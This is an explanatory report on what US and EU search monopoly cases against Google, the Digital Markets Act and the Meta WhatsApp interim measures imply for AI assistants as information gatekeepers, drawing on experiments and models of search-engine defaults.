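# What search monopoly cases teach about AI assistants as information gatekeepers

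## Search engines, AI assistants and the monopoly cases

A general search engine, such as Google Search or Microsoft's Bing, answers queries on any subject with a ranked page of links. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a conversational product built on a language model, and answers in its own words. For about two decades, most people in Europe and the United States looked things up with Google. It handled roughly 90 percent of American search queries for years, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. European and American courts and regulators have worked out in some detail how Google kept that position and which of its methods broke the law.

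Those findings now bear on AI assistants. People ask assistants many of the questions they once typed into a search box, and if a few companies end up supplying most of the answers, they will have considerable influence over what everyone else learns. How far the lessons of search apply depends on how much assistants resemble search engines, which is partly a technical question.

### How a search engine produces a list

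A search engine does most of its work before anyone enters a query. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and copy what they find. The engine organises the copies into a search index, which, like the index of a book, lists the pages where each word appears. When a query arrives, the engine pulls candidate pages from the index and ranks them using signals such as how well the text matches the query, which other sites link to the page, and what earlier users clicked after similar queries. It then displays the results, traditionally as ten blue links, along with adverts and often some boxes of its own, such as a map or a shopping panel.

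### How an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant is built on a large language model. The US District Court for the District of Columbia described these models in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued that September in the US case against Google, based on testimony from engineers and executives. A language model predicts the next token (a short word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Developers pre-train it on an enormous body of text, mostly from public web pages, and then post-train it on narrower material to make it good at particular jobs, such as answering questions or writing code. If someone asks when Abraham Lincoln was born, the model can answer 1809 without looking anything up, because that is the most likely continuation given its training text.

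This works well for facts that appear often in the training text and less well for obscure ones. The training data also stops at some date, and retraining takes weeks or months, so the model alone can't report this morning's news. When the data doesn't cover something, the model may produce a hallucination, a statement that sounds probable but is false.

The usual fix is grounding, which means giving the model retrieved documents to base its answer on. The assistant turns the user's prompt into a search query, sends it to a search engine and writes an answer from the results, often with links to the pages it used. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, described the process to the court as the model reading all ten links that a person would have seen. An assistant can skip retrieval for a request like drafting a birthday poem.

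A grounded assistant relies on a search engine, so the quality of that engine matters. Microsoft's Copilot relies heavily on Bing's ranking. OpenAI began building its own index because it had trouble with the quality of outside search suppliers. Google grounds its Gemini models with a technology called FastSearch, which is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but produces lower-quality results. Google also sells grounding to other companies through its cloud business, but those customers receive information drawn from the search results, not the ranked results themselves.

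Language models have also moved into search engines. In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, which places a model-written summary of the search results above the links. This report uses "answer engine" to mean any product that answers a question in its own written text, whether it is a separate assistant or a summary inside a search engine.

### What an answer leaves out

Suppose someone asks a search engine whether their city should bring in rent control. The results might include a newspaper column in favour, an economist's paper against, a tenants' union, a landlords' association and an encyclopedia entry. The engine's ranking matters a good deal, since a page at the bottom gets far less attention than one at the top. But the reader can still see the alternatives and who published them, and has to choose among them.

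Before the reader sees an answer, an answer engine has selected which sources to retrieve, which to follow where they conflict, what to omit and how confidently to word the answer. It may cite some pages, but the reader cannot see which others it retrieved and dropped, or which it never retrieved.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, describe AI assistants as combining several stages of producing knowledge (search, filtering, synthesis, presentation) in one interface. They worry that people will accept its output uncritically and lose the habit of asking where a claim came from. Their position paper relies on older research about people who over-trust automated recommendations, so it makes the risk plausible without showing how large it is.

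Assistants also differ from search less than the rent control example suggests. Google Search put direct answers on its results page before AI Overviews existed, and an assistant will set out the other side's case, but only if the user thinks to ask for it.

### Epistemic gatekeeping

Epistemic gatekeeping is control over which facts, sources and framings reach people who ask a question. Librarians and newspaper editors have some of this control. Google's was unusual because so many of a society's questions passed through one company.

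Having few companies supply answers is different from having little variety in the answers, though discussions of the subject often conflate these two kinds of concentration. Either can exist without the other. One dominant search engine can send its users to thousands of sites that contradict each other. Ten rival assistants, each with a tenth of the market, could give nearly identical answers if their developers had trained them on the same public web and grounded them in the same search index. This is plausible, given where training data comes from and that Google already sells grounding to other firms.

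Competition law, which the monopoly cases apply, can affect the number of companies but has no tool that acts directly on how similar their answers are. Whether more companies would bring more variety is an empirical question. One of the things Gutoreva and colleagues fear, that people will hand their judgment over to a machine, could happen even in a perfectly competitive market.

### What the law asks

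A company can be big without breaking antitrust law. Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American statute on monopolies, the government has to show that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power through conduct that excludes rivals, which doesn't include winning customers with a better product. European law is similar. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), a dominant position is lawful in itself, and the law punishes only its abuse, meaning conduct that hinders rivals by something other than "competition on the merits".

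In its American appeal, Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" and that this principle settles the case, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The parties agree on the principle but disagree about whether a company that pays to be the default, on exclusive terms, is competing on the merits.

The European judges have had to make similar distinctions. In the 2024 judgment they found Google's conduct unlawful given the characteristics of that market and the circumstances of that case, but declined to say that a dominant company always breaks the law when it treats its own services better than rivals'. They have been more relaxed about how much an authority must prove. In *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an authority need not always reconstruct what would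 have happened without the conduct, or show that the conduct could shut out a rival as efficient as Google.

Even so, each case of this kind requires proving abuse from the facts of a particular market. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead imposes standing duties on certain large platforms that the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates as "gatekeepers". These duties apply without anyone first proving that a practice harmed competition. In the DMA, a gatekeeper is a bottleneck between businesses and their customers, and the Act is not about what people come to believe.

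The Commission designated Google Search, the Android operating system, the Chrome browser and several other Google services in September 2023, and Google has had to comply in full since March 2024. The list includes no AI assistants, but the rules affect them indirectly. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google must give rival assistants access to Android features, and assistants that offer search functions may claim a share of its anonymised search data. The Commission can issue a specification decision, which sets out how to fulfil a duty and carries no fine, or it can find a breach and impose a fine.

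Duties set in advance are appealing partly because they should work faster, but the record on speed is only mildly encouraging. The Commission's Android decision spent eight years in the courts. Its DMA fine over search ranking came 28 months after it opened the investigation, but Google can still appeal, so the total length of the case is not yet known.

### The cases in order

- June 2017, *Google Shopping*. The Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for giving its own comparison shopping service better placement in search results than rival services got. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021, while finding no proof of harm to competition in general search itself, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024.
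- July 2018, *Google Android*. The Commission fined Google about €4.34 billion over the terms it set for phone makers and mobile networks, including a requirement to pre-install Google Search and Chrome. The General Court annulled one part of the decision in 2022 and cut the fine to €4.125 billion, which the Court of Justice confirmed on 2 July 2026.
- August 2024, the American liability ruling. Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington found that Google had broken Section 2, in a case that the Justice Department and 11 states had brought in October 2020.
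- September and December 2025, the American remedies. Mehta banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data and results with competitors, but refused to make it sell Chrome. He entered the final judgment on 5 December.
- July 2026, the DMA decisions. On 16 July the Commission specified how Google must open Android to rival assistants and share search data. A week later it imposed fines of €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million over app store rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

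The American case is still open, and a higher court could overturn the liability ruling, the remedies or both. Google filed its notice of appeal in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). In February, the Justice Department and a group of states appealed for tougher remedies. No date for oral argument had been set when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on 21 October. Both sides have asked for a date as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

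### What the 2024 ruling held

In the American case, Mehta held that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search services and in general search text advertising (the text adverts that accompany search results). It had done so through exclusive distribution agreements with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers. These made Google the default search engine, the one a device or browser uses unless the user changes the setting. The agreements kept rivals from building up the queries and data they needed to compete, and discouraged others from investing in search or entering the market.

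In the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Mehta held that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly, not that it had become dominant unlawfully or that dominance is itself an offence. Nor did he condemn the conduct at issue in *Google Shopping*. When the plaintiffs later asked him to stop Google from favouring its own products, he found no legal or factual basis for such an order. The harm he identified was to competition, and it included monopoly profits on text adverts. He did not rule on whether Google's results were slanted or left anyone worse informed.

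The 2024 ruling has almost nothing on assistants either. Lima-Strong (2025), in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, found two mentions of ChatGPT in it and none of OpenAI. No witness at the liability trial testified that assistants posed a near-term threat to search engines.

AI assistants came up throughout the remedies hearing in 2025, and Mehta extended the remedies to them because they meet many of the same informational needs as search. An antitrust remedy is supposed to reopen the market and prevent the violation from recurring, and he did not want Google's dominance in search to carry over to assistants. The definition in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December covers a generative AI product only if one of its main functions is answering questions on many different subjects from publicly available information.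 Including assistants was a precaution, since no court has found that Google or any other company holds a monopoly in them.

### Three mechanisms

Together, the cases describe three ways a search company can keep people's queries or turn them to its own advantage. Default placement puts its engine in front of people who never change the setting. In a data feedback loop, more users produce more click-and-query data (records of what users searched for, what the engine showed them and what they clicked), which improves the product and attracts more users. Self-preferencing is a platform treating its own services better than rivals' similar ones, as Google did with shopping.

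Default placement, the feedback loop and self-preferencing may each depend on a feature of search that assistants lack. Default placement may depend on people hardly thinking about which search engine their browser uses, whereas many people seek out an assistant by name. The feedback loop may depend on clicks, and someone who reads a written answer often clicks on nothing. The form of self-preferencing the Commission found in 2017 took place on a page where Google's service and its rivals' appeared together, so anyone could see which had the better position. A written answer may mention only one service, leaving no other to compare it with.

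## How default placement kept users with one search engine

### The contracts

Google paid for its default positions in other companies' products. Apple makes the Safari browser and decides which search engine handles searches typed into its address bar, so Google paid Apple to send those searches to Google. It had similar deals with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, with phone makers such as Samsung, and with the large American wireless carriers, which influence what comes installed on the phones they sell.

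Google licensed its Android app store for free to phone makers that also installed Chrome and put a Google search bar on the home screen. Under a separate agreement, it paid phone makers and carriers not to install rival search engines. A phone maker that signed only the licence could also install Bing, but it gave up those payments.

The payments were a share of advertising revenue. A witness for Google disclosed at the 2023 trial that Apple's share was 36 percent. If someone searched for "running shoes" in Safari and clicked an advert on Google's results page, and the shoe shop paid Google a dollar for the click, Google would owe Apple 36 cents. If the user had switched Safari to Bing, Google would have owed Apple nothing for that search.

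Apple therefore earned more the more its customers used Google. The arrangement also made bidding expensive for other search engines. One that earned half as much as Google from each search would have had to pay Apple 72 percent of its revenue to match the 36 cents.

Google spent about $26 billion a year on default placement, according to Judge Mehta's 2024 ruling, cited in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) puts Apple's part at about $20 billion. Mehta found that the contracts covered roughly half of all general search queries in the United States. Hovenkamp's figure of 70 to 80 percent covers all queries made where Google is the default, including those in Chrome, where Google sets the default itself.

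Google has long said that competition is "only a click away", and changing the setting is indeed easy. But it would make little sense to pay Apple so much if most people would have used Google anyway. At 36 percent, the deal pays for itself in the short run only if Google would otherwise lose more than 36 percent of its revenue from Safari searches. (The threshold would be lower if Google also worried about Bing growing stronger over time.)

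The payments show that Google expected people to stay with the default, but not why they do. Users may prefer Google, find the settings menu a nuisance, never think about switching, or not know what Bing is like. A choice screen, which makes users pick a search engine from a list, would spare them the settings menu and make them consider the choice, but they might still prefer Google or not know what Bing is like.

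### The experiment

Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment to tell these explanations apart. In March and April 2024 they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The researchers then dropped people who rarely searched, used search engines inconsistently or left early. Of the 1,461 people in the final analysis, about 96 percent were Google users.

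The researchers assigned the Google users at random to a control group or one of three treatments:

- Control. The survey showed people how to change their bookmarks, which has nothing to do with search.
- Active Choice. The survey asked people which search engine they wanted as their default and walked them through the settings, stressing that the decision was theirs.
- Default Change. The researchers offered $10 to anyone who would make Bing their default and use it for two days. After that, nobody prompted them to do anything.
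- Switch Bonus. The researchers offered $1, $10 or $25 for two weeks on Bing. A second survey then required people to choose a default, with no money attached.

Active Choice works like a choice screen, and it did almost nothing. Only 1.2 percent of Google users chose to move to Bing.

In the $10 version of Switch Bonus, 58 percent of Google users moved to Bing. When the money stopped and they had to choose a search engine in the second survey, 33 percent of those who had moved stayed with Bing. Everyone who had moved faced the same question as the Active Choice group, with the same help, but after using Bing for two weeks.

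In the Default Change group, 81 percent took the $10. Among them, Bing handled every search at first, but its share was down to 66 percent a week later, 60 percent a week after that and 46 percent by the two-month mark. That last figure is equivalent to about 37 percent (0.81 × 0.46) of the whole group, including those who turned the offer down. Measured directly, Bing's share across the whole group levelled off at 40 percent after four weeks.

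When Google users were asked which search engine they wanted, about 1 in 100 moved to Bing. In another group, whose default was switched to Bing for two days, well over a third of searches were still on Bing two months later. Random assignment means the two groups should have started with similar preferences. A default can evidently keep many people on a search engine they would never have picked from a choice screen.

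Some of those people had come to like Bing and others had not bothered to leave, and the Switch Bonus group helps to separate the two. People in that group had tried Bing and then had to choose a search engine. By the end of the experiment, Bing had 22 percent of searches across the whole group, compared with 2.5 percent in the Active Choice group. That suggests that trying Bing raised its share by nearly 20 points, and that inertia accounts for most of the further 18 points in the Default Change group. This split is rough, because the Switch Bonus and Default Change groups spent different lengths of time on Bing and faced different offers, but it fits the exit survey. Of those in the Default Change group who had kept Bing, 38 percent said they wanted to, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered.

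The results for people who started on Bing give critics of Google less support. When they had to choose a search engine in the survey, 14 percent switched to Google. Paying them to use Google for two weeks made no detectable difference to how many wanted to stay with it, which suggests that Bing users already knew what Google was like.

### The demand model

To predict what would happen under rules they could not test directly, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of how people choose between two search engines. In simplified notation, let *q* be how much better the average user believes the alternative to be than the default (a negative number if it seems worse). Let *x* be how far one person's taste departs from that average, and *c* the cost of switching, spread over the time the person will use the new engine. A user leaves the default only if she is paying attention and

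*q* + *x* > *c*.

Some fraction of users, φ, never pay attention. If S(*q* − *c*) stands for the share of people whose taste is strong enough to meet the condition, then the alternative's share of the market is

(1 − φ) × S(*q* − *c*).

People know the quality of the search engine they use but may misjudge the other one. After they try the other engine, its true quality replaces their guess in *q*.

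Google's share could be high because Bing is worse, because people think Bing is worse than it is, because switching takes effort, or because people aren't paying attention. The experiment helps separate these explanations. Choices in the Active Choice group show what people believe about Bing when there are no obstacles to switching. The gap between that group and the control group mostly reflects the effort of switching. The gap between Switch Bonus and Active Choice after the payments end reflects what people learned, and the gap between Default Change and Switch Bonus reflects inattention.

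The estimated switching cost is 0.4 cents per fortnight, which is practically nothing. An estimated 34 percent of people are always inattentive (confidence interval 20 to 41 percent). The median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks before trying it, and $2.99 afterwards.

Many Google users are close to indifferent between Google and Bing, so even a difference of 21 cents can affect which one they choose. A $1 payment gave Bing 31 percent of the searches in the group that received that offer. Some people strongly prefer Google, and even the $25 offer left about a quarter of searches with it. The model implies that correcting the 21 cents' worth of misjudgment would raise the share of fully attentive Chrome users who choose Bing from about 3 percent to 18 percent.

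A third of users never think about their search engine, but making them think about it changes little. Most inattentive Google users would pick Google anyway, given what they currently believe about Bing. Inattention starts to matter once the default or users' beliefs change.

### What other rules would do

The researchers then simulated several rules for the American desktop market, where Google and Bing together handle 93 percent of searches. In the table, the benefit to users is consumer surplus, the dollar value people place on using the engine they end up with.

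| Rule | Google's share | Change in benefit per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| As things stood | 88.9% | none |
| Choice screen on Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Active choice on both Chrome and Edge | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Bing as default on every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Full attention, free switching and accurate beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

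A choice screen on Chrome would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points. Choice screens used in Europe have not had much more effect. Google lost less than 2 percentage points on Android phones there, according to an article on the economics site VoxEU, and *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (Vasqez Duque, 2026) finds shifts typically below 2 percent.

Google's share would rise slightly if users of Edge, Microsoft's browser, also had to choose a search engine, because Edge defaults to Bing and some inattentive users would prefer Google. Those users receive nearly all of the $5.47.

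Making Bing the default everywhere gives it another 39 points, all of them from Chrome. In the model, the 34 percent of Chrome users who never pay attention stay with Bing, as do 18 percent of the rest, for a total of about 46 percent. That is more than the 36 percent at which Google's deal with Apple breaks even, though Safari users may differ from Chrome users. Some of the inattentive users much prefer Google but stay on Bing for years in the model. They are the main reason for the loss of $73 per user.

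The $73 loss depends heavily on how the model treats people with strong preferences. Allcott and colleagues cap the value of those preferences at $25 per fortnight, the most they offered anyone. With a cap of $50, the loss rises to about $110. But it is a little hard to believe that someone who would turn down $25 to avoid two weeks of Bing would put up with it indefinitely. If the people who minded most were the quickest to notice, the loss would be smaller.

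The researchers considered a version of this objection, in which people pay attention whenever enough is at stake. If that were true, most people in the Default Change group who preferred Google would have gone back to it, and Bing's share would have been little higher than the 22 percent it had in the Switch Bonus group. Bing's share was instead 40 percent, which rules out the strong form of the objection. A milder tendency for unhappy users to leave sooner could still lower the $73 figure.

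The most promising rule in the table makes Bing the default for two weeks and then shows a choice screen. Google's share falls by 15 points and users lose nothing on average. People get to try Bing, and the choice screen then prompts inattentive users who prefer Google to switch back. The calculation assumes that this happens once every six years, when people replace their computers, so two weeks with an unwanted default does little harm. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the policy would be hard to implement. A regulator would have to choose which rival to make the default and impose it on millions of people who hadn't asked for it.

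### Payments and the companies' responses

Judge Mehta banned Google's exclusive contracts but let it keep paying for default placement. In July 2026, MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* reported that antitrust enforcers had asked the appeals court to reverse that decision. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that without a ban on payments, Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct."

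Allcott and colleagues use a universal Bing default to approximate such a ban, reasoning that Microsoft would outbid the remaining search engines. This is a loose approximation because the whole shift in their simulation takes place on Chrome, which Google owns, so a ban on paying other companies would leave that default unchanged. Apple could also keep Google in Safari without payment if it thought its customers wanted that. The $73 is therefore a poor guide to what the states' proposal would cost.

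The simulation also holds the companies' behaviour fixed, whereas a company with a secure default may treat its users differently. Hovenkamp examines this possibility in a theoretical model. Search engines charge users nothing, but they can show more adverts, collect more personal data or skew the results towards what advertisers want. He treats these as a kind of price. When the leading search engine is the default, it can do more of these things without losing many users. Its default agreements also give weaker rivals less reason to invest, and might discourage a company like Apple from building its own search engine.

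Hovenkamp also shows how a default could matter a great deal even if switching were cheap. His model includes a data feedback loop, which magnifies any head start. Becoming the default raises a search engine's share by

σ / 2(*t* − η),

where σ is the switching cost, *t* measures how much people's tastes differ, and η measures how much the engine improves with use. This holds the amount of advertising fixed. To take some made-up numbers, if σ is 0.1 and *t* is 1, a default is worth 5 points of market share when use brings no improvement at all. If η is 0.8, the same default is worth 25 points.

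How much this matters in practice depends on how much extra user data improves search results. Allcott and colleagues tentatively estimate that the improvement is modest. Their experiment suggests that a small obstacle can also have large effects because people who stay with the default don't find out that they have underrated the alternative.

Hovenkamp's model, like the simulation, offers little support for giving every default to a rival. Doing so always makes users worse off in the model, usually by more than giving every default to the leader, because more people have to make an effort to reach the engine they prefer. Giving a rival the default on a single browser can benefit users overall, because it forces the leader to behave better on the other browsers. This is an argument against a blanket ban on default agreements, at least for smaller search engines.

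### Do people simply prefer Google?

In the American case, Google argues that it won because its product was better, and much of the experiment supports this. Before trying Bing, 61 percent of Google users rated Google "a lot better", while 1.3 percent rated Bing "a lot better". Even if users gave the choice their full attention, could switch effortlessly and had accurate beliefs about the search engines, Google would keep about three quarters of the desktop market.

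But many of those ratings came from people with little experience of Bing. People who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks gave an average rating of −1.43 beforehand, on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). Afterwards, their average rating had moved about half a point towards Bing but still favoured Google.

The researchers also had the extension secretly reverse the order of Bing's results for some participants, so that the least relevant links on each page came first. Before trying Bing, Google users had expected its links to be only slightly better than these participants rated the reversed results.

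It is less clear how much the quality of results affects which search engine people use. Scrambling the results lowered Bing's share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the margin of error includes both no effect and a loss of 9 points. Perhaps people care more about the look of the page or what they are used to.

People may have stayed with Bing out of habit as well as because they learned it was better than they had thought. In the exit survey, 66 percent of those who had actively chosen to stay with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it (they could give both reasons). Allcott and colleagues show that the predicted market shares are almost the same under either explanation. The difference matters more for Google's defence. If people come to prefer whichever search engine they have been using, then Google's default position created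 some of the preference for Google, and that part of the preference can't be used to justify the default.

This evidence supports Google's claim that it would lead a fair contest, but much of its lead comes from people never having tried another search engine. In the model, removing all the obstacles would raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent.

That estimate has several limitations. The participants were younger, better educated and more likely to be white than American adults in general. They also take surveys for money, so they may respond more than most people to a $10 offer. Reweighting the sample by age, income and education gave similar results, but it can't correct for an unusual interest in small payments. The researchers also left out people who regularly mixed search engines, who presumably know more about the alternatives. Some groups were small, with 136 people in Default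 Change and 149 Google users in Active Choice.

The researchers disclose ties to Google and Microsoft. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied Bing search logs. Gentzkow has done litigation consulting for Google and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funds. The team registered its analysis plan before collecting data, which limited its freedom to pick comparisons that favored either company. The results don't especially help either one.

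### Phones

The experiment covered only Chrome and Edge on desktop computers, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Google doesn't pay for the default on either browser, because it owns Chrome and Microsoft owns Edge. It pays the most for the default on Apple's devices, and Allcott and colleagues suspect that switching may be harder on phones.

*Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes an experiment on default search engines with fifteen conditions, six on desktop and nine on the iPhone. On iPhones, the researchers use Apple's Shortcuts feature to change the default search engine automatically, and they collect exported Safari histories to see what people do next. Some participants only have to select a search engine, some must change theirs, and some must keep the new one for at least a week. Others read about DuckDuckGo, a search engine that emphasises privacy.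 Some iPhone users see a ballot offering Google, Yahoo, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Ecosia. One version of the ballot puts Google at the bottom, and another leaves it out. Another condition makes DuckDuckGo the phone's default.

A later phase checks whether the changes last and whether people's opinions of the search engines have shifted. Kandula and colleagues were already collecting data in September 2025 but appear to have published only the design so far. The condition that sets the phone to DuckDuckGo comes closest to what Google pays Apple to prevent. If those participants go back to Google more slowly than the desktop users did, then the desktop experiment understates what Google gains from paying Apple.

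## How AI assistants reach their users

Most searches start in a browser's address bar or search box, so a search engine that was the default there got most of the traffic. AI assistants reach people in more ways. A user can open the ChatGPT app, hold down a button on an Android phone and ask Gemini, speak to Siri on an iPhone, read the summary above Google's search results, or message Meta AI inside WhatsApp.

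| Route | Who controls the placement | Who pays whom | How a user can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App or website (ChatGPT) | The user | Nobody pays for a default | Open a different app |
| Preinstalled on a phone (Gemini on Android) | Google and the phone maker | Google has paid Samsung | Install a rival, which may lack some features |
| Model inside another company's assistant (Google's models in Siri) | Apple | Apple pays Google | Use another assistant; Siri's own model stays the same |
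| Summary in a search engine (AI Overviews) | Google | Nobody pays for the summary, but Google pays for the search default | Filter the results or use another search engine |
| Assistant in a messaging app (Meta AI in WhatsApp) | Meta | Meta has tried to charge rivals | Message a rival's number, where Meta allows it |

### Gemini on Android and summaries in search

Google makes Android, but it still needs phone makers to cooperate. At the 2025 remedies hearing, Google executive Peter Fitzgerald testified that since that January Google had been paying Samsung monthly for each device with Gemini preinstalled. Judge Mehta's ban on exclusive contracts covers assistants but still allows such payments. Rivals have also won some placements. Lima-Strong reports that Mehta pointed to Perplexity's deal with Motorola and OpenAI's with Microsoft.

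An Android user can install another assistant, but it can't do everything Gemini does. *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission found rivals get only restricted access to key Android features. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to let Android users wake a rival assistant by voice and have it act inside other apps, for example to book a taxi. About 60 percent of EU users are on Android.

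Someone who switched Safari's default search engine from Google to Bing got all of Bing in the same search box. But an Android user who switches assistants may lose the voice command, so people can have a good reason to stay with Gemini besides inertia. A choice screen doesn't solve this problem unless the rival assistants it lists work equally well on the phone.

AI Overviews reach people who did not intend to use an assistant. Google owns the results page, so it can decide which queries get a summary without anyone's permission. Its payments to Apple now extend the reach of these summaries, since a search typed into Safari can return one. When Google launched the summaries in 2024, it offered no setting to turn them off, though users could apply a "Web" filter to a given search to see only links.

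After analyzing the browsing of 900 American adults, the Pew Research Center reported in July 2025 that 18 percent of their Google searches that March had produced an AI summary. The share was 60 percent for searches beginning with a word such as "who" or "why". Both shares may be much higher now, because the product changes quickly. The gap between them will probably last longer, because someone who types "facebook" to get to Facebook has little use for a summary. The overall share therefore understates how often people see a summary when they ask a question.

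### Google's models inside Siri

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year deal in a joint statement (Google, 2026). Apple would base its next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the language models behind Siri and its other AI features, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple had concluded "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology was the most capable foundation available. The features would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling requests too demanding for a phone.

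The two companies did not disclose a price. Bloomberg reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year, and the Financial Times reported that the deal was a cloud-computing contract. According to The Information, Apple would fine-tune the models (train them further for its own purposes) and control the interface. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* collects these reports and notes that the companies have confirmed few of the details.

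Apple released its new software on 14 September and brought the new assistant, Siri AI, to more languages on 26 October. iGeeksBlog's *Apple foundation models explained* lists five models behind Apple's features: two run on the device, two on Private Cloud Compute and one on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

Google uses the name Gemini for both its models and its own assistant, which has caused some confusion. *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (Lovejoy, 2026) explains that Siri AI draws on the models but is a separate product from the assistant. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said at a briefing in June, "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

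Google pays Apple roughly $20 billion a year for the Safari default, while Apple reportedly pays Google about a twentieth of that for the models used in Siri. The search deal buys Google an audience for its adverts, but in Siri Google supplies a component and Apple keeps the customer. A rival would therefore have to offer Apple a better or cheaper model to replace Google in Siri, whereas it would have to pay billions of dollars a year to win the Safari default. Mehta objected that exclusive payments in the search contracts kept competitors from the users they needed, but that objection doesn't obviously apply to the reported terms of the Siri deal. However, the same two companies negotiate both deals, and outsiders can't see whether the price of one affects the other.

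The new Siri was not available on iPhones in the EU at launch. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed regulators for rejecting its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that Apple had simply been unable to develop a solution that met European privacy and security requirements, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU.

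### Rival assistants in WhatsApp

Meta provides an interface that businesses use to connect their systems to WhatsApp. AI developers used this interface to offer assistants that people could message like any other contact. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*.

In October 2025 Meta announced a ban on general-purpose assistants other than its own, to take effect on 15 January 2026. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity had to leave. Several small developers complained, and the Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025.

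In March 2026 Meta agreed to let rival AI chatbots back into WhatsApp for a fee of $0.0625 per message, according to The Next Web's *Meta offers rival AI chatbots a limited free pass into WhatsApp*. If the fee applied to each reply, the provider of an assistant that sent someone ten messages a day would owe Meta almost $19 a month for that user. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). In May Meta offered free access up to a usage cap, with a fee beyond it.

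The Commission wanted more than that, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore the free access that rivals had before the ban, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The Commission can impose such interim measures when conduct looks unlawful "at first sight" and might do irreparable harm before an investigation ends. It had used this power only once before under the current rules. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest.

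ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July, but only in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. People reach it by messaging a phone number and don't need an OpenAI account. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, a law firm acting for Meta. The main investigation remains open, so nobody has yet ruled on whether the ban was illegal.

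Meta argues that people can also find assistants through app stores, operating systems, devices and websites, according to Euronext. This resembles Google's old argument that competition is only a click away. Meta also complains that some of the world's largest companies now get free use of a product that many European firms pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Ribera replies that Meta only has to return to the terms it offered until January. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the full decision, published in October, rejected the claim that rivals did not need WhatsApp, as well as a defence based on technical pressures.

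The 50 million figure partly supports both sides. Those people used ChatGPT inside WhatsApp when they could have downloaded its app, which suggests convenience matters. But they also sought it out even though Meta's own assistant was available in WhatsApp. After the ban, OpenAI directed its WhatsApp users to the app. The share who switched would be good evidence of how much placement matters, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published it. Comparing ChatGPT's use in Europe and elsewhere since July could be nearly as informative.

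### xAI's suit against Apple and OpenAI

Elon Musk's companies X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone's AI features on exclusive terms and shut out competitors (Reuters, *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*, 2026). Apple and OpenAI denied this and said the arrangement had never been exclusive.

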